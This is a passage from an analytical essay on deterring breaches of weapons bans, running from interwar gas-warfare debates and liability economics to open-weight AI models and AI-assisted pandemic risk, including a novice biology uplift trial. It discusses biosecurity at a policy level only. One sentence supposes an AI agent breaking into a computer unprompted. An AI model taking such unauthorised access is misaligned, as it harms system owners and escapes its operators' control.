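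These results are proofs about imaginary players, and the real incidents illustrate them but don't test them. The proofs also assume that a defender who is certain of the culprit will want to retaliate. History gives good reason to doubt this, particularly when outsiders must do the punishing.

### "After Detection—What?"

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later led the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, studied this problem for the research institute RAND when governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests. Much of the debate was about whether instruments and inspectors could detect a secret explosion. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection would not deter a violator who expected to gain more from the violation than he would lose from its consequences.

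In "After Detection—What?", a *Foreign Affairs* article of January 1961, Fred Iklé pointed out that a government that plans to break a treaty can also plan for what happens when others find out. He warned that it will not be deterred if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

Iklé wrote that world opinion was impotent, partly because "memory is so short", whereas Elihu Root had expected it to ruin any nation that used gas. Iklé saw a role for political and economic sanctions but expected them to affect cautious governments more than adventurous ones. Sanctions would also be hard to keep up, because the injured country might not want to endanger its other policies over a violation it could no longer prevent.

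Iklé divided military responses into two kinds. Restorative measures return the injured country to the position it would have been in without the treaty, for example by resuming its own tests. He thought these a poor deterrent because the violator gains if nobody notices and is no worse off if somebody does, or as he put it, "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had kept the treaty. The injured country would have to spend more on defence and risk a more intense arms race, and show beforehand that it was willing to do both.

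Retaliation with gas does not fit neatly into either category. It restores equality between the two sides, but a gas war can leave the first user much worse off than before. Retaliation was therefore a real threat under the Geneva Protocol, but only states with gas of their own could make it.

The means to punish must also survive the attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a RAND essay from the late 1950s, Albert Wohlstetter argued that nuclear weapons deter an attack only if the country that has them can still strike back afterward.

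A Soviet radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk illustrates Iklé's point. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced away from it. When the treaty was signed, such a violation seemed very unlikely because the United States would almost certainly detect it, as it did in 1983. Koch and colleagues conclude that the likelihood of detection did not deter the Soviet leaders, who assumed they could live with the American response.

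Two American administrations insisted that the radar come down, and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in September 1989. American firmness helped to end the violation but could not prevent it, because the Soviet leaders had not expected such firmness. In the formula, *f* therefore has to be the violator's own estimate.

The same study covers German rearmament after Versailles and forbidden weapons programmes in Iraq and North Korea. Fear of detection restrained Germany and Iraq to some extent, but all three governments usually cared more about breaking the rules than others cared about enforcing them. By 1927, for instance, Britain and France were tired of policing Germany. Koch and colleagues think it may be nearly impossible to deter a determined violator. They admit their sample may be skewed, since every case in it is a violation.

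Roberts notes that by 2001 responding to violations had become easier in some ways. Treaties had their own inspectorates and regular conferences, and governments had learned to aim sanctions more precisely. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci said sanctions played an important part in bringing North Korea to an agreement in the 1990s. But the shift from treaties between two superpowers to treaties with many members had also made responding harder. A breach in one region may pose no danger to members elsewhere, so they have little reason to punish it. East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's violations, and Middle Eastern states little in North Korea's. Governments that do not want to act may also find it convenient to dispute the evidence.

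The best reply to Iklé's objection is that governments can settle part of their response in advance. Koch and colleagues recommend that governments identify the most likely violations before signing a treaty, decide what to do about each, and never announce a red line they are unwilling to enforce. A public commitment makes it more embarrassing to do nothing, but the reasons for doing nothing remain, and a violator who knows them may not believe the commitment.

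### Choosing the penalty

In December 1932 the League of Nations specialists who had planned inquiries into gas attacks also considered penalties. They noted that a state that started an illegal war was already exposed to the League's general sanctions. If gas carried no further penalty, the state would have an interest in using it, "as the risk will be no greater". Italy was in this position when it used gas in Ethiopia three years later. So only the *additional* penalty for gas should count as *S* in the formula.

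The specialists therefore called for "special measures" against the use of forbidden weapons. Threatening such measures works only if the enforcers have penalties they haven't yet imposed. The League had left oil out of its sanctions on Italy, so it could have threatened an oil embargo, though Italy might not have believed the threat.

One proposal was to cut off the violator's supplies for chemical warfare. Sulphur, arsenic, bromine and iodine are very unevenly distributed, so an embargo might hamper some countries. But a state with a strong chemical industry could stockpile these materials beforehand or find substitutes. The specialists expected an embargo to have a limited and delayed effect on chemical warfare and no effect on germ warfare.

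If the treaty allowed reprisals in kind, every country would be tempted to prepare for them in peacetime, which the conference wanted to prevent. Some gases take time to produce on a large scale, so a country that waited until an enemy had gassed it would begin at a disadvantage. But if the treaty ruled out such reprisals, an aggressor could attack capitals, power stations and important factories with gas, knowing that nobody would respond in the same way. The committee thought this would greatly increase the temptation to use gas.

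The committee suggested a compromise but left the political decision to others. A victim could begin to prepare reprisals only after an official finding that the enemy had broken the ban. Other states would then send it experts and supplies to make up for lost time. If the neutral countries also joined in the reprisals, their combined industries would certainly be superior to the violator's. The committee excluded retaliation with germs from all these plans. The compromise deals with the incentive to stockpile, but a country under gas attack would have to wait for a ruling and then rely on foreign help. That was unlikely to reassure governments that had kept a right to retaliate under the Geneva Protocol.

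The committee suggested that the most effective sanction was help for the victim. Other states would let the victim use their chemical industries, laboratories and medical staff, and would send masks, protective clothing, disinfectants and remedies. A country with no experts to spare might contribute money. The specialists wanted every state to take part, because they thought regional schemes would be much less effective. They also wanted preparations to begin as soon as a complaint arrived, so that aid and penalties would be ready when the inquiry ended.

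Aid of this kind is a penalty only in the committee's broad sense of the word. It takes from the aggressor only part of the advantage he hoped to win, so it works by reducing *B*. It also avoids two of the difficulties with punishment, because it does not have to wait for attribution and is less dangerous than going to war or breaking off trade.

### Who can be deterred

Deterrence assumes that someone compares the risks with the gains before acting. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) describes American deterrence policy as requiring the enemy to understand that retaliation is possible and decide that the likely losses exceed the advantages. Leaders don't always weigh risks this well, since some misjudge their enemies or act in desperation. But a threat can deter without exact calculation, as long as a greater risk makes people more reluctant. Some governments treated armed and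 unarmed enemies differently, which suggests that they did respond to risk in this way.

States are in many respects the easiest violators to threaten, because they have trade, territory and armed forces to lose and cannot disappear. Their allies and their ability to retaliate also make them the hardest to punish. The people who give the orders may suffer little from sanctions that fall on the population. Delay weakens the threat further. The commander responsible for the chemical attack on Halabja was executed 22 years later, and someone who discounts the future by 10% a year would count a penalty that far away at about an eighth of its size. A government that expects to lose power anyway is in much the same position as the League's aggressor, since a further penalty adds little to what it already faces.

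The assumption that attackers weigh the consequences fits criminal groups that attack for money rather well. They want to survive and spend what they have taken, and they can choose another victim or another crime if the risk rises. But they are hard to catch, because investigators may know a group only by an online name that it can drop the next day, and its members may live in a country that will not arrest or extradite them. Victims can then put pressure on that country's government, though it may not be legally responsible for a group it merely tolerates.

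A lone attacker usually differs from a state in that he may be very hard to identify, but if he lives in a country with working courts they will probably punish him once he is identified, because no alliance depends on letting him go. If the probability of detection is 0.9, attribution 0.2 and follow-through 0.9, the penalty must exceed about 6 times the gain, which is close to the figure for the state in the earlier example. Better attribution would lower this multiple more than better follow-through could. The calculation is less helpful if the attacker does not think about being caught. The teenagers of 1998 presumably did not imagine that their intrusion might lead the United States to blame Iraq. It is also less helpful if the attacker acts out of hatred, because his gain is then satisfaction, and nobody can say what penalty would be several times as large.

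Harsher sentences will not deter attackers who expect to die. Only a threat to something that will outlive them, such as their cause or their organisation, can do that. Some governments have punished attackers' families, but that means deliberately harming people who may have done nothing wrong. Threats are more promising against helpers who expect to survive, such as suppliers and financiers. A ban that covers only use is weak here, because someone who only supplies the means may not have broken it.

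If an AI agent breaks into a computer without being told to, a penalty can influence only the company or user who runs it, and only if they thought a break-in was a real possibility when they decided how closely to confine and watch it.

### Where denial does better

Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. The specialists of 1932 included it in their plan. They wrote that protecting victims with masks and shelters would considerably reduce the military advantage of a gas attack, and they proposed an international information service on protection, partly to lessen the temptation to use gas. They also saw that masks could help an attacker whose own troops had to handle the gas. But a ban on masks would have achieved little, because industry used them too and an air force could drop gas bombs without them.

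Defences reduce the expected gain from an attack from *B* to *p* × *B*, where *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds. With the original figures, defences that stop four attacks in five reduce the required penalty from 7.4 times the value of a successful attack to 1.5 times. If the innocent face a 0.035 risk of punishment, the multiple falls from 10 to 2. Defences also help when nobody knows who attacked or when other governments refuse to act. They can even discourage attackers who expect to die, because those attackers may not want to die in a failed attack.

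Protection also has weaknesses. The committee warned that a victim's masks might be inadequate against a new gas or a very large attack. Defenders have to pay for protection even if nobody attacks, and an attacker may look for a target that has none. Repeated attempts are a particular problem with software. An attacker with a one-in-five chance of success on each independent attempt has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Defences work better if each failed attempt gives the victim a chance to find the attacker or close the gap he was using.

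Denial can also make punishment more credible. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, each attacker can hope another will be blamed, so discouraging one makes the others easier to deter. If ordinary security measures had kept the three teenagers out of the Pentagon's networks, American investigators would have had one less reason to doubt later evidence that pointed to a state.

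## Violations that cannot be undone

Threats and defences reduce the number of attacks but don't stop all of them, so a use-only ban will sometimes fail. Whether a society can tolerate these failures depends on how far it can undo the harm. Violations differ in whether anyone can stop the harm once it has begun, whether anyone can repair it or at least compensate the victims, and whether the courts, governments and international bodies that punish violators will survive it.

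A violation is irreversible if nobody can stop, repair or compensate for its main harm. If the institutions that enforce the ban also collapse, nobody will be left to enforce it against later violations.

| Violation | Can anyone stop it? | Can anyone repair it? | Will the institutions survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local gas attack | Yes, the gas disperses | Partly: doctors can treat survivors and crews can clean the ground | Yes |
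| Power failure lasting weeks | Yes, when engineers restore the supply | Mostly, apart from the deaths | Probably, though police, courts and banks need electricity too |
| Self-spreading epidemic | Perhaps not, since each case can cause more | Hardly, if deaths run into the millions | Uncertain: it depends on how deadly the disease is |

Every lethal attack would fail the question about repair if it were applied to each victim, so the table grades the harm to a whole society. Nothing could repair the deaths at Halabja, but the gas did not multiply and spread to other towns, and Iraq could still try the commander two decades later. A power failure does more harm the longer it lasts, but engineers can work towards a definite endpoint, when power is restored. An epidemic may have no such endpoint, because the pathogen multiplies.

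### General Sosnkowski's warning

General Kazimierz Sosnkowski, a Polish delegate, persuaded the Geneva conference of 1925 to put germs back into its ban. In his speech of 8 June, which Zanders quotes at length, he said that gas generally acts for a short time and in a limited area, whereas microbes multiply. Even a very small release could therefore have ever wider effects, and the people who started it could not control where or when it stopped. The disease would strike both armies and all the civilians around them, whatever the warring governments wanted. He added that germs were cheaper and easier to make than gas, and that a country could make them in complete secrecy.

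In the same speech, according to *The Polish Paradox* (Petersen 2025), Sosnkowski warned that a secret agent could carry the germs in a "small test tube" and that science had no adequate means of fighting the result. He had caught influenza himself, and his ten-year-old daughter had died during the 1918 pandemic.

Scientists whom the League of Nations consulted reported in 1924 that nobody could measure or localise the spread of typhus, cholera or plague, and that an epidemic would cross borders and might outlast the war. They therefore found it hard to see what military use it would have. They were probably right about most armies, since a general who wants to occupy a city has little use for a plague that will infect his own troops. But their argument doesn't apply to an attacker whose aim is to kill a great many people.

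Sosnkowski's later conduct complicates his warning. During the Second World War he was one of the exiled commanders of the Polish resistance, which used poison and bacteria against the German occupiers. According to Petersen, by March 1941 the resistance had counted 1,784 cases of disease, 149 of them fatal, and had infected 680 horses with glanders. In May 1944 alone it sent 745 letters contaminated with bacteria. Sosnkowski ordered an increase in biological attacks at least once. Petersen considers the campaign a breach of the Protocol, because Germany had not used such weapons against Poland first. Fear of a penalty is unlikely to have much deterred people whose country was already under a murderous occupation.

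The campaign also shows that biological weapons differ greatly in how far they spread. A contaminated letter mainly endangers whoever opens it. Tetanus and botulism, which Sosnkowski listed beside plague and cholera, do not pass from person to person. His argument applies in full only to contagious diseases.

### Why the ban has to outlive a breach

After an ordinary breach, the authorities can punish the offender, which warns others, and make him compensate his victims. They can also find out why the rule failed and change it. After the gas attacks on Iran and in Syria, for example, governments strengthened the procedures for investigating violations of the ban. These changes came too late for the people already killed, but they could help in later cases.

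In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares an error that people survived with one that they would not have. Scientists on the American atomic bomb project wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. In 1954 their successors calculated that a new type of hydrogen bomb, tested under the name Castle Bravo, would explode with the force of 6 million tons of TNT. The force was 15 million tons, because a form of lithium that they had assumed would play no part added to the explosion. Fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Physicists could correct that mistake, whereas a mistake in the earlier calculation would have left nobody alive to do so.

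Bostrom thinks some large dangers can be dealt with without acting in advance. Greenhouse gases take a long time to build up to dangerous levels and each polluter adds only a small part, so a government can hold polluters to account afterwards, and it does not matter much if a few escape. An enforcer cannot wait for a violation if a single one does all the damage.

### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

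Economists have studied a similar choice in accident law. The law can leave people free to take risks and make them pay for any harm they cause, which is liability, or it can require precautions beforehand, which is regulation. Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which appeared in its final form in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984, identifies four conditions that determine which is better:

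1. Do the people who take the risk know more about it than the authorities do? If so, liability has an advantage, because it lets them choose their own precautions.
2. Could they pay for all the harm? If not, liability gives them too little reason to be careful.
3. Might they escape a lawsuit? This weakens liability in the same way.
4. How much does each system cost to run? Courts deal only with cases in which someone has suffered harm, whereas a regulator has to check people who may never cause any.

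Shavell, who taught at Harvard Law School, suggested that the law broadly follows this logic. It mostly leaves ordinary accidents to liability and sets rules in advance for activities that seriously endanger health or the environment.

Liability gives a company little financial reason to prevent damage far beyond what it can pay for. In a hypothetical example, a company with assets of $1 million runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected payment is only $1,000. It has no financial reason to spend $2,000 on a precaution that would remove the risk, even though the precaution costs far less than the expected damage. If the company also has an even chance of escaping a lawsuit, its expected payment falls to $500. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers also have limited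 funds.

Liability would work poorly against someone who used an open-weight model to start an epidemic, because he could pay for almost none of the damage and investigators might never find him. Differences in knowledge favor liability, since developers usually understand their models better than officials do. Shavell was writing about accidents, and a deliberate killer also faces prison. But a prison sentence cannot exceed one lifetime, however many people he killed.

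Penalties still have some use. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. In the model, regulation alone does not reduce risk by the right amount because the regulator knows too little, and liability alone does not because some offenders cannot pay or never face a lawsuit.

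### The arithmetic of many actors

A violation that needs to happen only once becomes more likely as more people are able to commit it. Let *N* be the number of people or groups with the ability, *q* the chance that any one of them commits the violation in a given year, and *T* the number of years. The chance that one actor gets through one year without a violation is 1 − *q*. If the actors decide independently, the chance that nobody commits it in the whole period is

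(1 − *q*) to the power *N* × *T*

The figures below are for ten years. They are only illustrations, as nobody has measured *q* for an act of this kind.

| Able actors | Yearly chance for each | Expected number of violations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.05 | about 5% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 5 | 99.3% |

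Suppose that better policing and heavier sentences halve *q*. With 1,000 able actors, this also halves the risk of a violation, but with 100,000 a violation remains almost certain. Cutting the number of violations from ten to five would still be a great success for the police if each were a local gas attack, but it would be worth very little if a single violation could start a pandemic. To bring the risk for the larger group down to 10%, the authorities would have to reduce *q* almost a hundredfold, to about 1 in 9.5 million.

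The assumption of independence matters a great deal, because the actors' chances of success may all depend on the same fact, such as whether a certain method of making a weapon works. Suppose there is an even chance that *q* is zero because the method fails, and an even chance that *q* is 1 in 50,000 because it works. The average is still 1 in 100,000, but the risk from 100,000 actors is now about 50%. Imitation can make a second attack more likely, but it does not change the chance of the first.

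### How fast the number of able actors grows

Once an open-weight model is released, nobody can take it back. *N* therefore rises permanently when such a model has a dangerous ability previously found only in closed models, which stay on company servers. How soon that happens depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January at four months. Its earlier estimate was three months. On an index that combines many tests into a single score, the gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its findings, gives a lag of about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

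The true gap may be wider than Epoch's index suggests. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to Epoch's average, the lag would be nearly eight months. But people who run private tests may use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can make a model look weaker than it is.

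On either figure, open-weight models usually match a closed model's general ability within a year. *N* is still smaller than the number of people who download them, because an attacker also needs skill, materials and equipment, and the largest open models run only on expensive machines. A lag of a few months gives a developer time to test a closed model and warn governments about what open ones will soon be able to do, but it is too short to negotiate a treaty. As Bostrom points out, states need time to agree that there is a problem, settle the terms and set up the means to carry them out, and after decades of effort they have achieved only limited nuclear disarmament.

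### A vulnerable world

Bostrom considers an extreme version of the problem of many actors. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global economic output of more than half, lasting over a decade. He argues that at present no state can reliably stop every small group from acting, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

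He imagines five moderately skilled people working for a year on a weapon. If the result were a small nuclear bomb, which destroys one place, most cities would probably survive. If it were a disease that spread and could kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

Bostrom concludes that deterrence is inadequate for sufficiently destructive technologies because such people exist, "even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught". He also expects little from reducing their number, and estimates that halving it would lower the risk by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive a new technology will be. One person might be able to kill a million people, a billion or everyone, and each of these may be about equally likely. Halving the number of dangerous people prevents disaster only if the original number would have been enough to cause it and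 half that number would not. If the possibilities span four powers of ten, those cases make up about 7.5% of the range.

His general remedy is much stronger policing and global governance. He describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software scans the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

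### The case against acting on the worst case

Societies have recovered from terrible harm before. In 1918 the Polish government registered 673,000 cases of typhus and 141,500 deaths, according to Petersen. Influenza, cholera and a war with Soviet Russia also struck the country within about two years, yet its institutions survived, and in 1925 its government could still send Sosnkowski to Geneva. A critic can reasonably ask for evidence that a new epidemic would be worse than this. The best answer is that natural diseases did not evolve to kill as many people as possible, so they do not show how deadly a designed one might be. But this argument only concerns what is possible, not how likely it is.

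Estimates of the likelihood are weak. In his 2018 blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had compared the lethality of weapons through history and saw no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do. Sandberg found that the deadliest weapons needed large support teams, and that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles were about equally lethal per dollar. This is a fair challenge to claims that the danger has been rising steadily, but a weaker objection to Bostrom's hypothesis, which is about inventions that do not exist yet. Hanson also wrote before today's AI models existed.

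Past predictions both overstated and understated the danger of these weapons. According to Zanders, the Czechoslovak statesman Edvard Beneš told the League in 1923 that chemical and bacteriological weapons threatened "the very existence of mankind and civilisation". Many people expected fleets of aircraft to gas whole cities, which did not happen even in the Second World War. Thorvald Madsen, one of the bacteriologists the League consulted, thought germ warfare was of no real importance for the time being, but German saboteurs had already used germs against animals in the First World War.

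Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad policy. For every unlikely disaster that would justify more government power, someone can describe an equally unlikely one that would justify less, and the two are hard to weigh against each other. Bostrom mentions several dangers of his remedy. Constant surveillance could protect a tyrant from revolt and make everyone else timid. If a fanatical movement captured a world government, it could stop anyone from trying an alternative. Hanson criticises Bostrom for saying little about how serious these dangers are.

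The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that surveillance might create some of the people it is meant to catch. He argues that totalitarian rule radicalises many of those who come to want civilisation destroyed. His main example is a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, but the idea is plausible. Ćirković would rather resist totalitarian movements and map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can recognise the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. He offers both measures as additions to Bostrom's proposals. If Bostrom is right that halving the number of dangerous people helps little, mapping technologies is the more useful measure, though nobody knows whether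 it can be done.

Governments should also ask whether they could undo a restriction. A parliament can repeal a licensing rule that turns out to be unnecessary, though companies and patients may have lost years of research by then. It may never be able to dismantle a worldwide surveillance system, because whoever controls the system could use it against those who try. The danger of a self-spreading disease can therefore justify narrow restrictions in advance, even when its probability is very uncertain. The case for prior restrictions depends much more on how often a harm is likely to happen if engineers or doctors can stop it.

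## A pandemic agent designed with AI

Nobody is known to have used AI to design a contagious pathogen and then made and released it. If someone did, doctors might be unable to stop the epidemic, and later penalties could not undo it. Attacks, accidents, natural epidemics and ordinary research have involved comparable stages, so they give a rough idea of who might notice each stage and how long it might last. The examples below include the anthrax spores that someone mailed to American journalists and politicians in 2001 and a mass food poisoning that members of a religious group caused in Oregon in 1984.

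| Stage | Who could notice | How long a comparable step has taken |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The developer, if the model runs on its servers | Hours, for a drug company's search for toxic molecules |
| Production | Suppliers, colleagues, intelligence services | Between two days and several months, for the anthrax spores |
| Release to first patients | Probably nobody | One incubation period, often days or weeks |
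| Recognition of an outbreak | Doctors, hospital laboratories, health agencies | About three weeks for COVID-19, three months for Ebola in West Africa |
| Suspicion of intent | Epidemiologists, police | Days for the anthrax letters, about a year in Oregon |
| Attribution | Police, forensic laboratories, intelligence services | More than eight years for the anthrax letters |

A ban on running an AI model to design a pandemic agent would apply as soon as the design work began. Under a ban on release, the authorities might not recognise a breach until long after people fell ill.

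### What AI adds to the design

Two kinds of AI system could help design a pandemic agent. Biological design tools learn from genetic sequences or protein structures and propose new ones. General-purpose models such as Claude and ChatGPT can explain published research, plan experiments and suggest why one failed.

Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI design tools to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These viruses do not infect humans, as RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) points out, so the experiment did not show whether the tools could design one that does. It also did not test how well a virus spreads between people, the property that matters most in a pandemic. Researchers can quickly check whether a virus kills bacteria in a dish, but they have no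 comparable test for spread through a city, so an attacker could not be sure beforehand that a new design would work.

Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, accepts that AI tools beat experts at some design tasks, but argues that they cannot invent a virus from nothing or replace the supply chain an attacker would need.

Developers of general-purpose models describe each model's abilities and risks in a document called a system card. OpenAI classes a model as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. In 2025 the company applied this label to GPT-5's reasoning model as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. By July 2026 it was treating all three versions of GPT-5.6 as High, including the cheaper ones, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The label determines which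 safeguards OpenAI applies, but it does not measure how many novices would succeed.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's accounts of two more specific tests of GPT-6.2. In one, an outside company asked the model to run several weeks of laboratory work by itself, in simulation and with harmless organisms. OpenAI admits that it has not yet decided what result would be concerning. In the other, two experts in pandemic science used a version without safeguards and played an attacker who lacked specialist knowledge and was looking for ideas. They reported that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. This finding is mildly reassuring about beginners with no plan, but it is little evidence about a specialist who already has an idea and wants help carrying it out. Outsiders cannot check the finding because OpenAI considers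 the details too dangerous to publish.

### Beginners in the laboratory

A pandemic agent designed with AI cannot cause harm until someone makes it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with this step. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked alone on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They had no instructions or guidance on which materials to choose.

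The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to two groups. One group of 76 could search the internet but not use AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each volunteer was in.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference too small to mean anything. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but not by a statistically significant margin. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the volunteers' chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.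 The AI group also got further before failing. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded with AI than without it.

The trial was too small to settle the question, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, while experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Its main result is therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit from the models of mid-2025 than against a modest one.

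Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that the models did not help more partly because some skills are easier to learn by watching. But SecureBio and RAND analysed the volunteers' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Better models could remove that obstacle even if users' manual skills did not improve.

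Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst case. The models are now more than a year old, and later ones may make fewer mistakes or direct automated equipment. But the trial also made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker, because the volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and did not have to join the separate steps into a complete project.

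The trial also did not include trained biologists. Filippa Lentzos, a researcher at King's College London, expects AI to amplify expertise rather than replace it. She therefore considers states and well-funded organisations with their own laboratories the more immediate risk, according to Playtech's Romanian report *AI ar putea schimba regulile jocului în dezvoltarea armelor biologice*. The trial's results are consistent with her view but can't confirm it. A trial that gave experts the same tools would test it better but would be harder to run safely.

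### From release to suspicion

The League of Nations' specialists noted in 1932 that an infection has no visible effect until its incubation period ends. The first patients may then seem to have an ordinary illness. The earliest known patients with COVID-19 fell ill in the first half of December 2019, and the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of a cluster in Wuhan on 31 December. Ebola spread in Guinea for about three months before laboratories identified it in March 2014. In both cases the disease had already reached people unknown to the first investigators.

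Doctors can isolate patients without knowing whether anyone infected them on purpose, but the police might not begin an inquiry until somebody suspects a crime. In Oregon, 751 people fell ill after members of a religious group contaminated restaurant salad bars with bacteria. Health officials at first thought restaurant workers had probably spread the bacteria by accident. The police found the true cause about a year later, after the group's leader had accused some of his followers.

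A designed pathogen might arouse suspicion sooner. Jakob and colleagues list unusual severity and resistance to medical treatment among the signs of a possible attack, and a laboratory can now read a virus's genome within days. A genome unlike that of any known relative would attract attention immediately, but the virus might have come from an unstudied animal or a laboratory accident. An attacker could also choose a design that resembled a natural strain. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American panel, warns that AI could design agents that escape existing methods of attribution, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. No public case shows that anyone has done this.

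### The anthrax letters

Investigators of the 2001 anthrax attacks had several advantages. The attacker had put the spores in envelopes, some of which the police recovered, and anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. Twenty-two people developed the disease between 4 October and 20 November, and five of them died. The FBI took over the inquiry once it found the letters.

The inquiry still lasted until 19 February 2010. The Justice Department reported that 25 to 30 full-time investigators had conducted more than 10,000 interviews on six continents. They spent years on one scientist, Steven Hatfill. The department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) has a section on his elimination as a suspect. The department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could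 charge him, so no court examined the case. The Harvard National Security Journal (2010) quotes the department's explanation that limits on scientific methods had held back the early work.

The scientists had to develop many of their methods during the inquiry. When they grew spores from the letters, some colonies looked different from the rest, and they traced the differences to genetic mutations. They developed tests for four of these mutations and looked for them in samples of the same strain from laboratories around the world. The results pointed to a flask at Fort Detrick.

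At the FBI's request, a committee of scientists reviewed this work. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) contains several findings that weaken the link to the flask:

- The spores in the letters did not come directly from it. Someone would have had to grow a new batch.
- The same mutations might have appeared independently in another culture, and the investigators had not examined this possibility rigorously.
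- The laboratories had not all prepared their samples in the same way, because the FBI's instructions were imprecise.
- The time needed to prepare the spores might have been two or three days or several months, so it revealed little about who had the opportunity.

The committee concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. Its chair, Alice Gast, called the evidence "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated" (Associated Press, 2011). The FBI replied that it had also relied on traditional police work. The committee had not reviewed the evidence from that work and took no position on Ivins's guilt.

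Late in its work, the committee also learned of samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly worked on anthrax. Tests of those samples for the strain in the letters had given inconsistent results, and the committee asked for a fuller review. If investigators had received such results in the weeks after 11 September 2001, they might have blamed the wrong people.

An epidemic would probably offer investigators less evidence. There might be no envelope, and a contagious pathogen mutates as it spreads, so samples from later patients differ from what the attacker released. The FBI could compel American laboratories to hand over samples, but it could not compel a foreign government to do so.

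### The unresolved origin of COVID-19

There are no serious allegations that anyone spread COVID-19 on purpose, as Jakob and colleagues note. The inquiry into its origin is still relevant because whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory accident is a simpler question than who carried out an attack. After more than 7 million deaths, investigators still do not know the answer for certain.

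In 2020, WHO's member states asked it to study the origin of SARS-CoV-2. A joint team of Chinese and international experts visited China early in 2021, and later that year WHO set up a permanent advisory group of 27 experts. After 52 meetings, the group published its conclusions on 27 June 2025. It found that the available evidence favours a jump from animals to humans, either directly from bats or through another species. It could not rule out a laboratory-related accident, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. It found no scientific evidence that the virus was deliberately altered in a laboratory and then escaped, as The Conversation's *How conspiracy theories about COVID’s origins are hampering our ability to prevent* (2025) reports.

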